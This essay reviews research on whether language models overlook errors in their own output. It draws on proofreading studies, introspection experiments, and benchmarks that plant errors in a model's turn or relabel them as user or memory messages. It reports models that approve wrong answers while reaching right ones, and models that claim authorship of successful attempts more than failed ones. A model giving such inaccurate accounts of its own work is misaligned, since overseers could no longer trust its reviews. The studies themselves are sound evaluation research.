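The task was also unusual because students knew there were errors to find, and there was about one every 25 words. An author giving a draft a final check may expect to find none. If that expectation makes people careless, it might affect authors more, since they have already tried to write the text correctly. None of these experiments tested that.

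### Errors inserted while people type

The proofreading studies waited at least 20 minutes before showing writers their text. Logan and Crump (2010) instead altered what skilled typists saw on the screen as they typed single words, when their intention should be freshest. The computer inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly and corrected some of their actual mistakes.

When Logan and Crump asked typists to report their errors, the typists took the blame for errors that the computer had inserted and took credit for words that it had corrected. But they slowed down briefly after pressing a wrong key, even when the screen displayed the right word, and did not slow down after errors that the computer had inserted. Logan and Crump concluded that people detect typing errors in two ways, one based on the screen and the other on their keystrokes.

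The typists believed what the screen showed, much as the speakers in Lind and colleagues' experiment believed a recording of a word they had not said. If the typists had instead read what they meant to type, they would have missed the inserted errors and reported the word as correct. But a single word is easy to check, and the typists knew they had to report errors, so the result is weaker evidence about an author checking two pages of text.

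The slowing of a typist's fingers is a sign of error that no outside reader could have. But it seems to have had little influence on what typists reported, and an author who returns to a draft the next day can presumably rely only on the text.

### How much of the belief survives

Burgoyne combined his four comparisons and found that authors did worse by 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 worse to 0.35 better. Given how much his students varied, that is about one percentage point worse, with an interval from about six points worse to four points better. The interval is approximate because some students took part in two of the comparisons. He estimated that an experiment would need 4,298 participants to detect the average effect reliably.

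There is therefore no good evidence that, after a short delay, people are much worse at finding slips in their own writing than in someone else's. They may be slightly worse, and the disadvantage may be larger when they have just gone over the text many times. The main evidence for a substantial disadvantage is Daneman and Stainton's result, which larger experiments did not reproduce.

The belief that writers miss more errors in their own text may be strong partly because authors hear about the errors in their own published work but seldom find out what they overlooked in a colleague's. People also overestimate how well they proofread. *Metacognition and proofreading* (2016) reports that both younger and older adults were overconfident about the share of errors they had found. A writer who expects to catch nearly everything will be surprised by each error that remains, and may attribute it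 to having written the text.

It still makes sense to have someone else check a draft, because another person may know things the author does not. That reason would apply even if authors read their own words perfectly. The evidence from human writers is too weak to justify expecting language models to be blind to their own slips.

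## What a language model keeps of what it meant to write

A student who types "like" for "life" already had the right word in mind. A language model writes one token at a time and need not have chosen a word or sentence before it starts writing it. The closest thing it has to an intention is information in its internal states that favors one continuation over others. Whether that information helps or misleads the model when it later reviews its output depends on where the model stores it and for how long.

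### How a model writes one token

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token in the context as a long list of numbers, called the state at that position. It updates this state in a series of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, but never from later ones. After the last layer, the model turns the state at the final position into a probability for every token it could write next.

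Software then chooses one token. It can take the most probable one every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token joins the context, and the process starts again. The software also stores results from earlier positions in a key-value cache, so the model doesn't have to process the whole context again for each new token.

Suppose that after "5 × 16 =" a model gives 80 a probability of 97% and 96 a probability of 0.1%. (These figures are invented, and some models write numbers digit by digit.) Greedy decoding will produce 80. Random sampling will produce 96 about once in a thousand tries, and that would be a slip, because the model gave 80 a higher probability. If the model instead gives 96 the highest probability and writes it, the error is not a slip, and reading by intention does not apply. Most errors in ordinary use are probably closer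 to this second case, since models seldom write tokens they give a very low probability.

### Why pasted text leaves the same trace

People can remember having written something, but a model has no such memory. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare a model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. Each time, the person can read the board and add one word. Similarly, the model computes each new token using only the tokens so far, then adds it to the end. The model's cache of earlier computations doesn't change this, because the model could recompute everything in it from the tokens.

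Let *h*(*i*, *l*) be the state at position *i* after layer *l*. Before the first layer, *h*(*i*, 0) depends only on token *i* and its place in the sequence. Each layer then computes *h*(*i*, *l*) from the previous layer's states at positions 1 to *i*. So after every layer, the state at position *i* depends only on tokens 1 to *i*, regardless of who or what chose them.

A model's states are the same whether a 96 came up by chance or an experimenter pasted it in, provided all the other tokens are the same. In both cases the state at the equals sign favors 80 and the next position holds 96. A developer who replays the whole conversation to the same model in a new session also recreates these states, apart from tiny rounding differences, and so has in effect set up a same-conversation review. But moving the text from the model's own turn into a user message changes the states, because role markers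 are tokens too.

Hidden reasoning is the main complication in practice. While a model writes its answer, its internal states draw on any reasoning that came before. If the system later drops the reasoning, the model must recompute the answer's states without it, and they lose whatever they had taken from it. Pasting in only the answer recreates these recomputed states, not the ones the model had while writing.

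Without a record of authorship, a model has to infer from the text whether it wrote something. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs such as indie and blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text favoring the other option into the model's own turn. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether any of its earlier text had come from elsewhere, it identified between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on the insertion method, and never misidentified its own text as inserted. More thorough ways of asking raised the detection rate to as much as 95% for inserted reasoning.

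Models often used clues that an outsider could use too. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models attributed the text to another source, while an uncharacteristic preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. In coding transcripts, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim authorship of successful attempts than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited stray formatting tags that the testing software had added.

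Models find it harder to notice edits within their reasoning. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) altered the first half of a model's reasoning and had the model finish it. Accuracy at detecting the changes was at best modestly above chance, and the difference was usually not statistically significant.

### Where an intention could survive

If the model wrote "5 × 16 is 80" in its reasoning, and the reasoning is still in the context, a reviewer can read the intended answer there. Even without the reasoning, the states at earlier positions may contain information about what the model was about to write. A model that still has the request can also usually redo the multiplication.

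Stored plans and fresh calculations are less distinct in a model than in a person. Any copy of a model that receives the same tokens will have the same plan in its states, so the plan is not a private memory. A reviewer in a fresh session that sees only the finished work lacks the tokens that produced the plan. Adding the request lets it work out much of what the author was trying to do. But if the request and output arrive together in one user message, the input no longer includes the point where the author was about to begin its reply, which is where it may have formed its plan.

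### Plans for words still to come

The best-known evidence of such plans comes from rhyming poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Its states at the line break represented "rabbit" before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. They could also make the line end with "green", which did not rhyme, by inserting a representation of that word.

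Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the Plan?* that this was a small number of examples from one closed model. They tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For each pair of rhymes, they calculated the average difference between the model's states on lines ending in one rhyme and lines ending in the other, then added this difference to the model's state at a single position near the end of the first line. Gemma 2 9B normally followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they pushed it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with 1 billion parameters.

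Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, reach a more cautious conclusion. They could read the coming rhyme from states at the line break in three families of models, but only Gemma-3-27B causally relied on that information. Their results may differ from those of Maar and colleagues because of where each team intervened. Maar and colleagues used either the line break or the last word before it, whichever worked better. Changing the last word might only alter which sound the model has to match, without showing that it has already chosen a rhyme. But that would not easily explain why the middle of the line also changed, so some models probably do plan a little way ahead.

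Language models don't seem to plan very far ahead. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), five Qwen-3 models completed sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters planned for that word consistently. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* reports that even large models seldom plan far ahead when completing couplets. A model reviewing a 300-line patch it wrote is therefore unlikely to have a complete intended version in its internal states to compare the patch with. It may have a written outline in its reasoning and expectations about the next few words at each point.

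### What happens when 80 meets 96

The stored expectation can be precise for a single calculation. A token's surprisal measures how unexpected it was and is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. With the invented figures above, 80 would have had a surprisal of 0.03, while 96 has a surprisal of 6.9. Later positions can attend both to the equals sign, where the state encodes 80 as the likely next token, and to the 96 that follows it.

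The model could use this mismatch to find the error, much as conflict between competing words may alert a speaker. It could also take 80 from the earlier state and continue as though the text matched, which would be reading by intention. Both outcomes depend on the same stored 80, so finding it inside a model isn't enough to predict whether the model will catch the error. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B often reached the right final answer without naming the wrong line. It might have relied on a stored value, but ignoring the line and redoing the multiplication would have produced the same result.

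Large models sometimes correct or point out errors without being prompted to. *Judge Decoding* (2025) forced Llama-405B to continue from wrong tokens. In one case, the user had asked for code to double every number in a list, but the forced beginning would have tripled them. The model then added code that subtracted one copy of each number, which made the result correct. When it could no longer repair an answer, it often pointed out that the answer was wrong.

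Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, tested 19 open models by replacing each "the" they wrote with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and making them continue from there. In every model, average surprisal over the eight tokens after a swap was higher than in a normal answer, by 0.06 to 0.54. Models remarked on the odd word in 1% to 46% of replies, and those with the largest rise in surprisal were not the ones that remarked on it most. Fewer than 0.1% of replies stated that a word had been substituted. When "Rowboat" appeared in its answer about the days of the week, one model apologized and wrote that it had meant to say "That's all!", much like the speakers who took the blame for a word they had only heard in their headphones.

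Cetoli interprets the rise in surprisal to mean that all the models registered the swap internally. They did in a weak sense, but a stray "scarf" would make the next few words harder to predict no matter who wrote the text. The result is better evidence that models often don't comment on an internal disturbance than that they compare their words with what they meant to write.

### Disowning a word and then claiming it

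*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey 2026, first published by Anthropic in 2025) reports a more direct test. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that or it was an accident. Models typically said it was an accident.

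He then repeated the test, this time adding a pattern of activity associated with "bread" to the model's states at the positions of the original sentence, before the forced reply. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often, and when it accepted the word, it made up a reason for having thought of it. The conversation contained the same tokens in both versions, so the altered states must have caused the change. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, and neither did adding the "bread" pattern after the forced reply, at the follow-up question.

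Lindsey describes two ways a model could decide whether it had meant a word. It could work out again what it would have said, or it could consult the prediction it stored at the time. He thinks some models, especially Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, consult stored predictions. The experiment does not fully separate the two, because he altered the states for the sentence itself. A model that worked out its reply again would have to use that same sentence, with "bread" mixed into it. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence accurately, but a model can copy a sentence accurately and still work out the wrong reply from it.

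In the untreated trials, where the earlier states did not match the word in the text, the models usually objected to the word. If they read by intention, we would expect them to overlook it. But this is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the follow-up question pointed to the word and suggested that it might be an accident. A model reviewing its own output has to find the error without such help. Lindsey also stresses that these abilities are unreliable, and he used only one or a few prompts for each experiment.

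### Computing the right sum without using it

A model can also have the right answer and fail to compare it with the text. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, on word problems that required a single addition. All four could compute the sums with 100% accuracy. The experimenters then asked them to judge written solutions, some containing an error.

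When only one number was wrong, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", three of the models correctly judged both the flawed solution and its correct counterpart in at least 86% of cases, while Qwen2.5-1.5B did so in about 60%. When the same wrong number appeared in both places, so that Jane had 16 apples, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 12%, and the other models also had great difficulty.

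Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the check to certain attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between positions. These heads, in the lower and middle layers, compared the two written numbers with each other. The correct sum became readable only in the upper layers. A transformer's middle layers cannot use what an upper layer has computed at an earlier position, so the correct sum was not available where the check took place. When the researchers copied a state from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B into layer 1, the model's accuracy on the consistently wrong solutions rose by about 81 percentage points.

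The models appear to have read the digits correctly and checked only whether the two numbers matched, so this failure does not look like reading by intention. A model that read 13 where the text had 16 would also have approved the solutions with only one wrong number, because both numbers would have seemed to be 13. The models might have done better if they had written out the calculation, since a written 13 becomes a token that even the lowest layer can use. The solutions came from templates rather than from the models, and current models are far larger, so the same gap may not exist in a modern reviewer that reasons before it answers.

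### Second thoughts after an answer

Even under greedy decoding, a model can reject an answer it has just written. The position after the answer can attend to the question and the whole answer, so its state may contain a judgment that was unavailable while the model was writing. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, examined the state of Gemma 3 27B at the line break immediately after its answers to trivia questions. A simple classifier could predict from that state whether the model would approve the answer, with an AUROC of 0.986. Predictions from the model's stated confidence and token probabilities, combined with whether the answer was right, had an AUROC of 0.908.

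That state also weakly predicted which wrong answers the model would correct (an AUROC of 0.61, where 0.5 is chance). When Gemma eventually gave its verdicts, it approved 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. It was better at telling right from wrong when the experimenters gave it answers it had not produced, even plausible ones. This isn't good evidence that Gemma is blind to errors in its own text, because its own wrong answers were the ones it had rated most likely, and those would usually be harder for it to reject than someone else's.

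In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) report similar signals in mathematical reasoning. A classifier using the states of Qwen2.5-3B separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.95. The model expressed almost as much confidence in its wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5) as in its right ones (4.87). Yuan and colleagues go too far in describing the model as concealing what it knows. Part of the signal may reflect the problem's difficulty. When they compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, the difference was moderate in three models and small in a fourth.

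They also tried to use the signal to improve the answers, with little success. Even when they prompted the models to retry only the wrong answers, accuracy rose by just one percentage point. The signal may be more useful to an outside program. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) trained a small add-on to predict a model's failures from its states and attention patterns, and it did so better than large external judges.

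These signals need not involve any memory of an intention. They arise when the model processes the finished text, and by the derivation above they would be identical if someone had pasted the same answer into the same place.

### Reading through misspellings

Models sometimes replace what is on the page with what they expect, at least when they read from images. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters on printed pages and asked 15 systems to transcribe them. A model given "prbolem" will often write "problem". Restoring the original word accounted for between none (Gemini 3 Flash) and 59% (olmOCR, a model specialized in reading documents) of a system's errors on scrambled English words. Two traditional text-recognition programs, which have no language model to supply a likely word, never restored the original.

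Lee and colleagues then asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read single highlighted words. It restored the correct spelling of 4.9% of scrambled words, but of none in which random letters had replaced the original ones. Of the 20 words it restored, 19 were in the quarter of cases where the model's internal state was closest to its state for the correct spelling. It restored short words most often, and none with eight or more letters.

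On average, the model attended more to altered words than to correctly spelled ones, so Lee and colleagues conclude that it notices the error but fails to act on it. Their data do not quite support this, because the average covers all the altered words, and attention was slightly lower in the group that contained nearly all the restored ones. The model may hardly have noticed those misspellings.

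In a text-only review, a misspelled word reaches the model as different tokens from the correct spelling, but the model can still recover the intended word as it processes the text. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) scrambled long words and compared the internal states that three Llama models produced for the scrambled and correct spellings. By the last layer, the states for lightly scrambled words were almost the same as those for the originals, while the states for fully scrambled words were only partly similar. Removing the surrounding words made little difference, so the models seem to have relied mainly on the letters.

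This repair may be part of how models recognize words in general. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that switching off neurons that seemed to respond to typos reduced accuracy at identifying words more than switching off random neurons did, whether or not the words were misspelled. Context probably matters more when an error produces another real word. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti, 2025) suggests that words such as "form" and "from" usually appear in such different contexts that a model can easily tell which one belongs.

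A reviewer that reads "prbolem" as "problem" might fail to report the misspelling, whoever wrote it. The cause would be general knowledge of English, which a different model would also have and a fresh session would not remove. Reading by intention would depend instead on what the author meant to write.

No experiment appears to have tested this directly in language models. A test would need to keep the wrong text the same and change only the strength of the stored intention, which Lindsey's method makes possible in principle. An experimenter could show a model "5 × 16 = 96", strengthen the representation of 80 at the positions before the answer, and ask the model to copy the line and then check it. If the model wrote 80 in its copy, or objected to 96 less often than it did without the strengthening, it would be reading what it meant instead of what was written. If it objected more often,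 the stored 80 would be helping it find the error.

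## Errors planted in the model's own turn

Researchers have come closer to testing the other possible causes by placing the same wrong text in different parts of a conversation. If a model corrects an error in a user's message but continues past the same error in its own turn, lack of knowledge cannot explain the failure.

### One error in two places

Tsui's benchmark has three levels of difficulty. The easiest consists of 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with answers that are off by one or the wrong way round. For the middle level, GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake into worked solutions to 1,313 school word problems. The hardest has 448 solutions to more advanced mathematics problems, each containing a real error made by a language model.

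As in the 1 + 1 example, each wrong solution appears either at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, to which the model writes a new reply. Tsui counts a success whenever the model ends with the right answer, whether or not it mentions the error. The blind spot is the relative loss of accuracy from having the error in the model's own turn:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

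On the easiest level, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% of the time when it was in the model's own turn. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.427 ÷ 0.997, or about 57%. A model that did equally well in both versions would have a blind spot of zero.

The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Four of them averaged 62.8% on puzzles about logical order and shuffled objects, so the effect is not confined to mathematics. Individual models differed widely. On the easiest level, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected 0.4%, presumably not because it lacked knowledge of the alphabet.

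Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can also be large when the difference in success rates is small. On the hardest level, Llama-3.1-8B got 18.1% of answers right with the error in the user's message and 2.0% with the error in its own turn. The blind spot is 89%, but the success rates differ by only 16 percentage points.

A more serious problem is that nobody asked these models to check anything. When a wrong answer is already in the model's own turn, the reply may look finished and the model can stop. When the answer is in the user's message, the model has to write something and will often work through the question. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the role label from that of the position in the turn. A developer who asks a model to review its patch gives it both an instruction and a new turn, so 64.5% is not an estimate of how often review in the same conversation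 fails.

### The effect of "Wait"

Tsui also added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn and let the model continue. The table shows the share of correct final answers, averaged over the 14 models.

| Position of the error | Easiest | Middle | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's own turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's own turn, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
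| Model's own turn, then "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |

Adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which would take it from 64.5% to about 7%, so the models could already correct most of these errors. Some reasoning models write the word without help. QwQ-32B, for example, began its continuation with "Wait," on about three-quarters of the problems at the middle and hardest levels.

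Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. People who write example answers for models polish them, and people who rate answers prefer polished ones, so the data contains few replies that go wrong and then recover. In five common training sets, the median example contained no correction words such as "Wait", "Hmm" or "Hold on". In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

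To test the explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 examples from one of those two collections, nearly all on subjects other than mathematics. The blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Part of the reduction came from the model getting worse at correcting errors in the user's message, where its accuracy on the middle level fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. But most of it came from the model getting better at correcting errors in its own turn, where its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

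In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models and also found that it usually comes from training data. Of 14 models that did not use the word before developers fine-tuned them on reasoning text, 13 used it afterwards. Another 18 models that did not use the word received only reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, and just one of them started to use it. Yet those 18 models' scores on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 points. A model can evidently become much better at mathematics without learning to write "wait", so the word's frequency is a poor measure of how well a model checks its work.

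The effect of "Wait" on work that is already right is less clear. Every problem in Tsui's benchmark contained an error, so a model that rejected whatever came before "Wait" would have scored well. In one model that Kou and colleagues followed, reinforcement learning made such words a better sign of an error, but the model also wrote them more readily. In their exploratory test, inserting "Wait" seemed to make models revise correct steps too. They consider the test inconclusive because other models labeled the revisions, and they found that such labels can reverse the trends that human raters see.

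Tsui also encouraged correction without adding any words. For two small models, Tsui calculated the average difference between the internal states that the two placements of an error produced, and subtracted it while the model processed the last token of an error in its own turn. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the middle level rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Because the text stayed the same, this is good evidence that the model's internal representation of whose turn it is, or of its position in the turn, makes correction less likely. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the states in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

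### The same claim under another label

Chen and colleagues, unlike Tsui, asked the models to check their work. They left the wrong line in the model's reasoning, added an exact copy of it in a new message, and then gave the instruction to check. The copy appeared as a message from the user, as calculator output, or in a system message inside a block labeled "memory". For comparison, they also gave the instruction without any copy. They counted a response as a success only if the model named the line as wrong and rejected it.

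The study tested nine models in 12 combinations of model and problem type, with 30 problems in each. In 10 of the 12, at least one label significantly increased the share of errors the model flagged, and the largest gain in each of those 10 ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. The gains in nine combinations remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Llama-3.3-70B gained the most, on puzzles about ranking five people or things. It flagged none of the 30 errors without a copy and 28 when the copy came from the user. A quick recalculation would not have exposed these errors, because checking a ranking takes several steps of reasoning.

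No label worked best everywhere. Presenting the copy as a calculator result raised Phi-4's flagging rate on arithmetic from 20% to 93%, but Llama-3.3-70B's only from 0% to 3%. The most detailed results are for Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic:

| What the experimenters added before the audit instruction | Errors flagged |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.7% |
| A copy inside the model's own reasoning | 23.3% |
| A copy in a system message, with a meaningless tag | 30.0% |
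| A copy in square brackets, with no new role | 33.3% |
| A copy after "NOTE:", with no new role | 36.7% |
| A copy between neutral tags, with no new role | 40.0% |
| A copy in a user message | 43.3% |
| A copy as a calculator result | 43.3% |
| A copy in a system message, labeled "memory" | 70.0% |

Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning added only 6.7 points, which could easily be chance. The gain from the memory label therefore did not come merely from the claim appearing twice or appearing just before the instruction.

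The table fits less well with the view that the role label itself produces the gain. A user message did about as well as neutral tags with no new role, and a system message with a meaningless tag did slightly worse. Each row covers only 30 problems, so a gap of 10 points is three problems. For this model, nearly half of the gain seems to come from setting the line apart in any way, and much of the rest from the word "memory". Chen and colleagues agree that the wording of the tag was decisive here.

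The copy may also work as a hint. A user who repeats one line of a solution and then asks for an audit seems to be pointing at that line, whereas a repetition inside the model's own reasoning does not suggest that anyone doubts it. The duplication control cannot rule out this explanation. The possibility matters in practice because a developer who wants a review usually does not know which line to repeat. Chen and colleagues accept that their method needs a separate way to find the suspect line first.

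In the first of their conditions with a user message, they put "Wait," in front of the copy. This was seldom better than the copy alone and sometimes much worse, and they conclude that the word is incidental to the effect Tsui found. That conclusion goes too far, because they put the word in a user's message, where models tend to object to errors anyway, while Tsui put it in the model's own turn, where models tend not to.

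### Right answers and unflagged errors

Chen and colleagues think the model lacks what they call addressability, the ability to treat a line of its own reasoning as a separate claim that it can name and reject. When they gave Qwen2.5-72B a general warning that its intermediate arithmetic might be wrong, it flagged none of the 30 errors.

The results for Llama-3.3-70B on arithmetic show how little flagging has to do with the final answer:

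| Copy of the wrong claim | Errors flagged | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70.0% |
| Calculator result | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| User message | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| System message labeled "memory" | 86.7% | 56.7% |

None of the differences in final answers was statistically significant, for this model or for Qwen2.5-72B. Relabeling therefore exposed errors but did not clearly improve or worsen the answers. In Tsui's benchmark, by contrast, where the error was placed strongly affected final answers. The results probably differ because Chen and colleagues always asked for an audit, which could prompt a model to solve the problem again regardless of where the error was.

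An older experiment also suggests that flagging an error and silently avoiding it are different behaviors. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) added either 1 or 101 to a number in three models' written reasoning and read the continuations by hand. All three models recovered more often from the larger error. With that error, GPT-4 named the mistake more often and recovered silently less often, while Claude 3 Opus named it slightly less often and recovered silently much more often. GPT-4 also recovered least often when the same wrong number appeared twice, much like the small models that only checked whether two written numbers matched.

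Someone who wants only the answer to a word problem may not care whether the model mentions the error. But an error in a patch or a report stays there until someone changes it, even if the model would have used the right value in its next step. An overseer therefore needs to score what the reviewer reports, because a reviewer can reach the right final answer and still approve work it should have rejected.

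The wording of the request may also matter. Chen and colleagues tried five versions of the audit instruction with Qwen2.5-72B. The version that asked for any wrong value "by name" had the highest flagging rate without a copy, 33.3%, and the memory label added only 6.7 points. They draw no strong conclusion from a single case, but developers could easily try this wording.

### Selected failures and small samples

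Chen and colleagues selected hard cases, so the starting rates were low and left room for large gains. The samples were also small. When the researchers repeated the test of Qwen2.5-72B without a copy, at settings that should have given the same result, the flagging rate was 30.0% instead of 16.7%. The memory label again had an advantage of about 50 points, so an effect of that size is reliable, but many of the smaller differences are not.

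The experiment included no correct lines, so a model that rejected everything in a memory block would have scored perfectly, and the false-alarm rate is unknown. Most of the scoring was automated. Qwen2.5-72B judged all the responses, including its own. A second model agreed with 82.5% of Qwen's verdicts on its own responses and at least 90% of its verdicts on other models' responses.

Planted errors also differ from the ones models make. Tsui took errors that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors in a user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the test. Tsui regards this as a minimum for the share of errors the models could have caught. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, or failed for some other reason. Larger models could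 correct a quite different share.

### Models that reason before they answer

Most leading models now reason before they answer, and in Tsui's benchmark such models had a small or negative blind spot. Qwen3-14B averaged 11.7% correct answers over the three levels with its reasoning mode off and 84.3% with it on. The pattern in Chen and colleagues' data is similar but less uniform. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B flagged 76.7% of the errors without a copy, and DeepSeek-R1 flagged every error in 57 trials, so relabeling could add little. But Qwen3-30B, also in reasoning mode, flagged only 53.3%, and the memory label raised that by 30 percentage points.

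Errors in a model's earlier turns can also cause new ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total by looking up numbers in a list, and planted wrong totals in their earlier replies. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Each update was scored on its own, whether or not the previous total was right, so the drop in accuracy was not just one mistake carried forward. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reasoned before each reply were unaffected.

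Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found that models were much less resilient when the planted text was in the reasoning itself. They started a model's reasoning with a wrong solution, or with thoughts about an unrelated question, and let the model continue. Accuracy dropped by as much as 92% of its original level. Telling the model to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a wrong solution helped considerably, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level.

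One of these models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which had almost no blind spot in Tsui's benchmark. The two results are compatible because Tsui compares two placements of an error, while Yang and colleagues compare models with and without a wrong start. A model can have a blind spot of zero and still miss many errors in both places. The amount of wrong text also differed, and a complete mistaken solution is harder to abandon than a single line. The reasoning models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment could start reasoning afresh each turn, whereas Yang and colleagues' models had to continue reasoning that had already gone wrong. Reasoning seems to protect a model better against errors in its earlier answers than against errors in the reasoning it is still writing.

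### Errors that the model never meant

The models in these experiments had not intended the planted errors. Chen and colleagues' models had solved each problem correctly before the false line was added, and GPT-4.1 had written the mistakes at the middle level of Tsui's benchmark. So a model cannot have missed such an error because it remembered intending it. The hardest level is a partial exception, because a language model produced those errors and some of the tested models might have made them too. The results should also apply to slips a model makes by chance, since its internal states depend only on the tokens, not on who chose them.

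Some of the failures look like the opposite of reading by intention. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the question is about a polynomial and the planted thoughts are about photosynthesis. They read 30 cases in which their largest model had failed after being given the start of an irrelevant thought. In 28 of them, the model had continued that line of thought. In 29, it had stopped at least once to reconsider, but only to check a detail of the irrelevant problem. A model that does this is relying too much on the text in its context and is no longer keeping track of what it was supposed to write.

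Reading by intention could still explain the silent recoveries that Chen and colleagues observed. It could also explain why a model stops after "The answer is 3", since a model that read the 3 as a 2 would have nothing to add. But Chen and colleagues' models often rejected the wrong claim when it was copied under another label, even though the context still gave them reason to expect the right value. They therefore cannot have been reading the right value into every copy.

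A narrower version of the explanation may still hold, in which a model relies on its expectations only when reading text in its own turn and reads everything else as written. For someone deciding where to put a text for review, this version and leniency make the same prediction. The copying test proposed earlier could distinguish them, because a lenient model should copy the 96 correctly and still not report it as an error.

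## Reviewing real work in the same conversation or in a fresh one

Experiments with planted errors show how a model treats a mistake that someone else inserted into its turn. In ordinary use, the model makes the mistakes itself, and researchers first studied that case by asking models to reconsider their answers.

### Asking a model to think again

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, without telling them whether they were right. GPT-4's accuracy on school word problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

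Earlier studies had reported improvements, but some of them used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop, so the model reconsidered only its wrong answers and could not spoil a right one. With the same help, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense questions. Huang and colleagues also pointed out that a review takes extra responses, which a developer could instead use to solve the problem several times and take the most common answer. In a related test with nine responses per problem, copies of GPT-3.5 that debated one another got 83.0% right, while a majority vote got 88.2%.

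Leniency does not explain these failures. When GPT-3.5 changed its answer to a word problem, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to fix a wrong one. *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for models told, "Are you sure? Think and answer again." OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, abandoned 13.2% of its right answers to yes-or-no questions, and its accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 58.8% of its right answers. Asking "Are you sure?" affected Llama-3-8B's internal scores for the two answers in much the same way as telling it "You are wrong", so the model may have taken the question as a hint that it had made a mistake.

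Results have improved since then. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models and found that a second pass often raised accuracy. The gains were largest on a logic task where the model must assign true or false to each variable to make a formula true. Such a solution can be hard to find but is easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On a mixed set of reasoning problems, tasks with more easily checked answers also tended to show larger gains.

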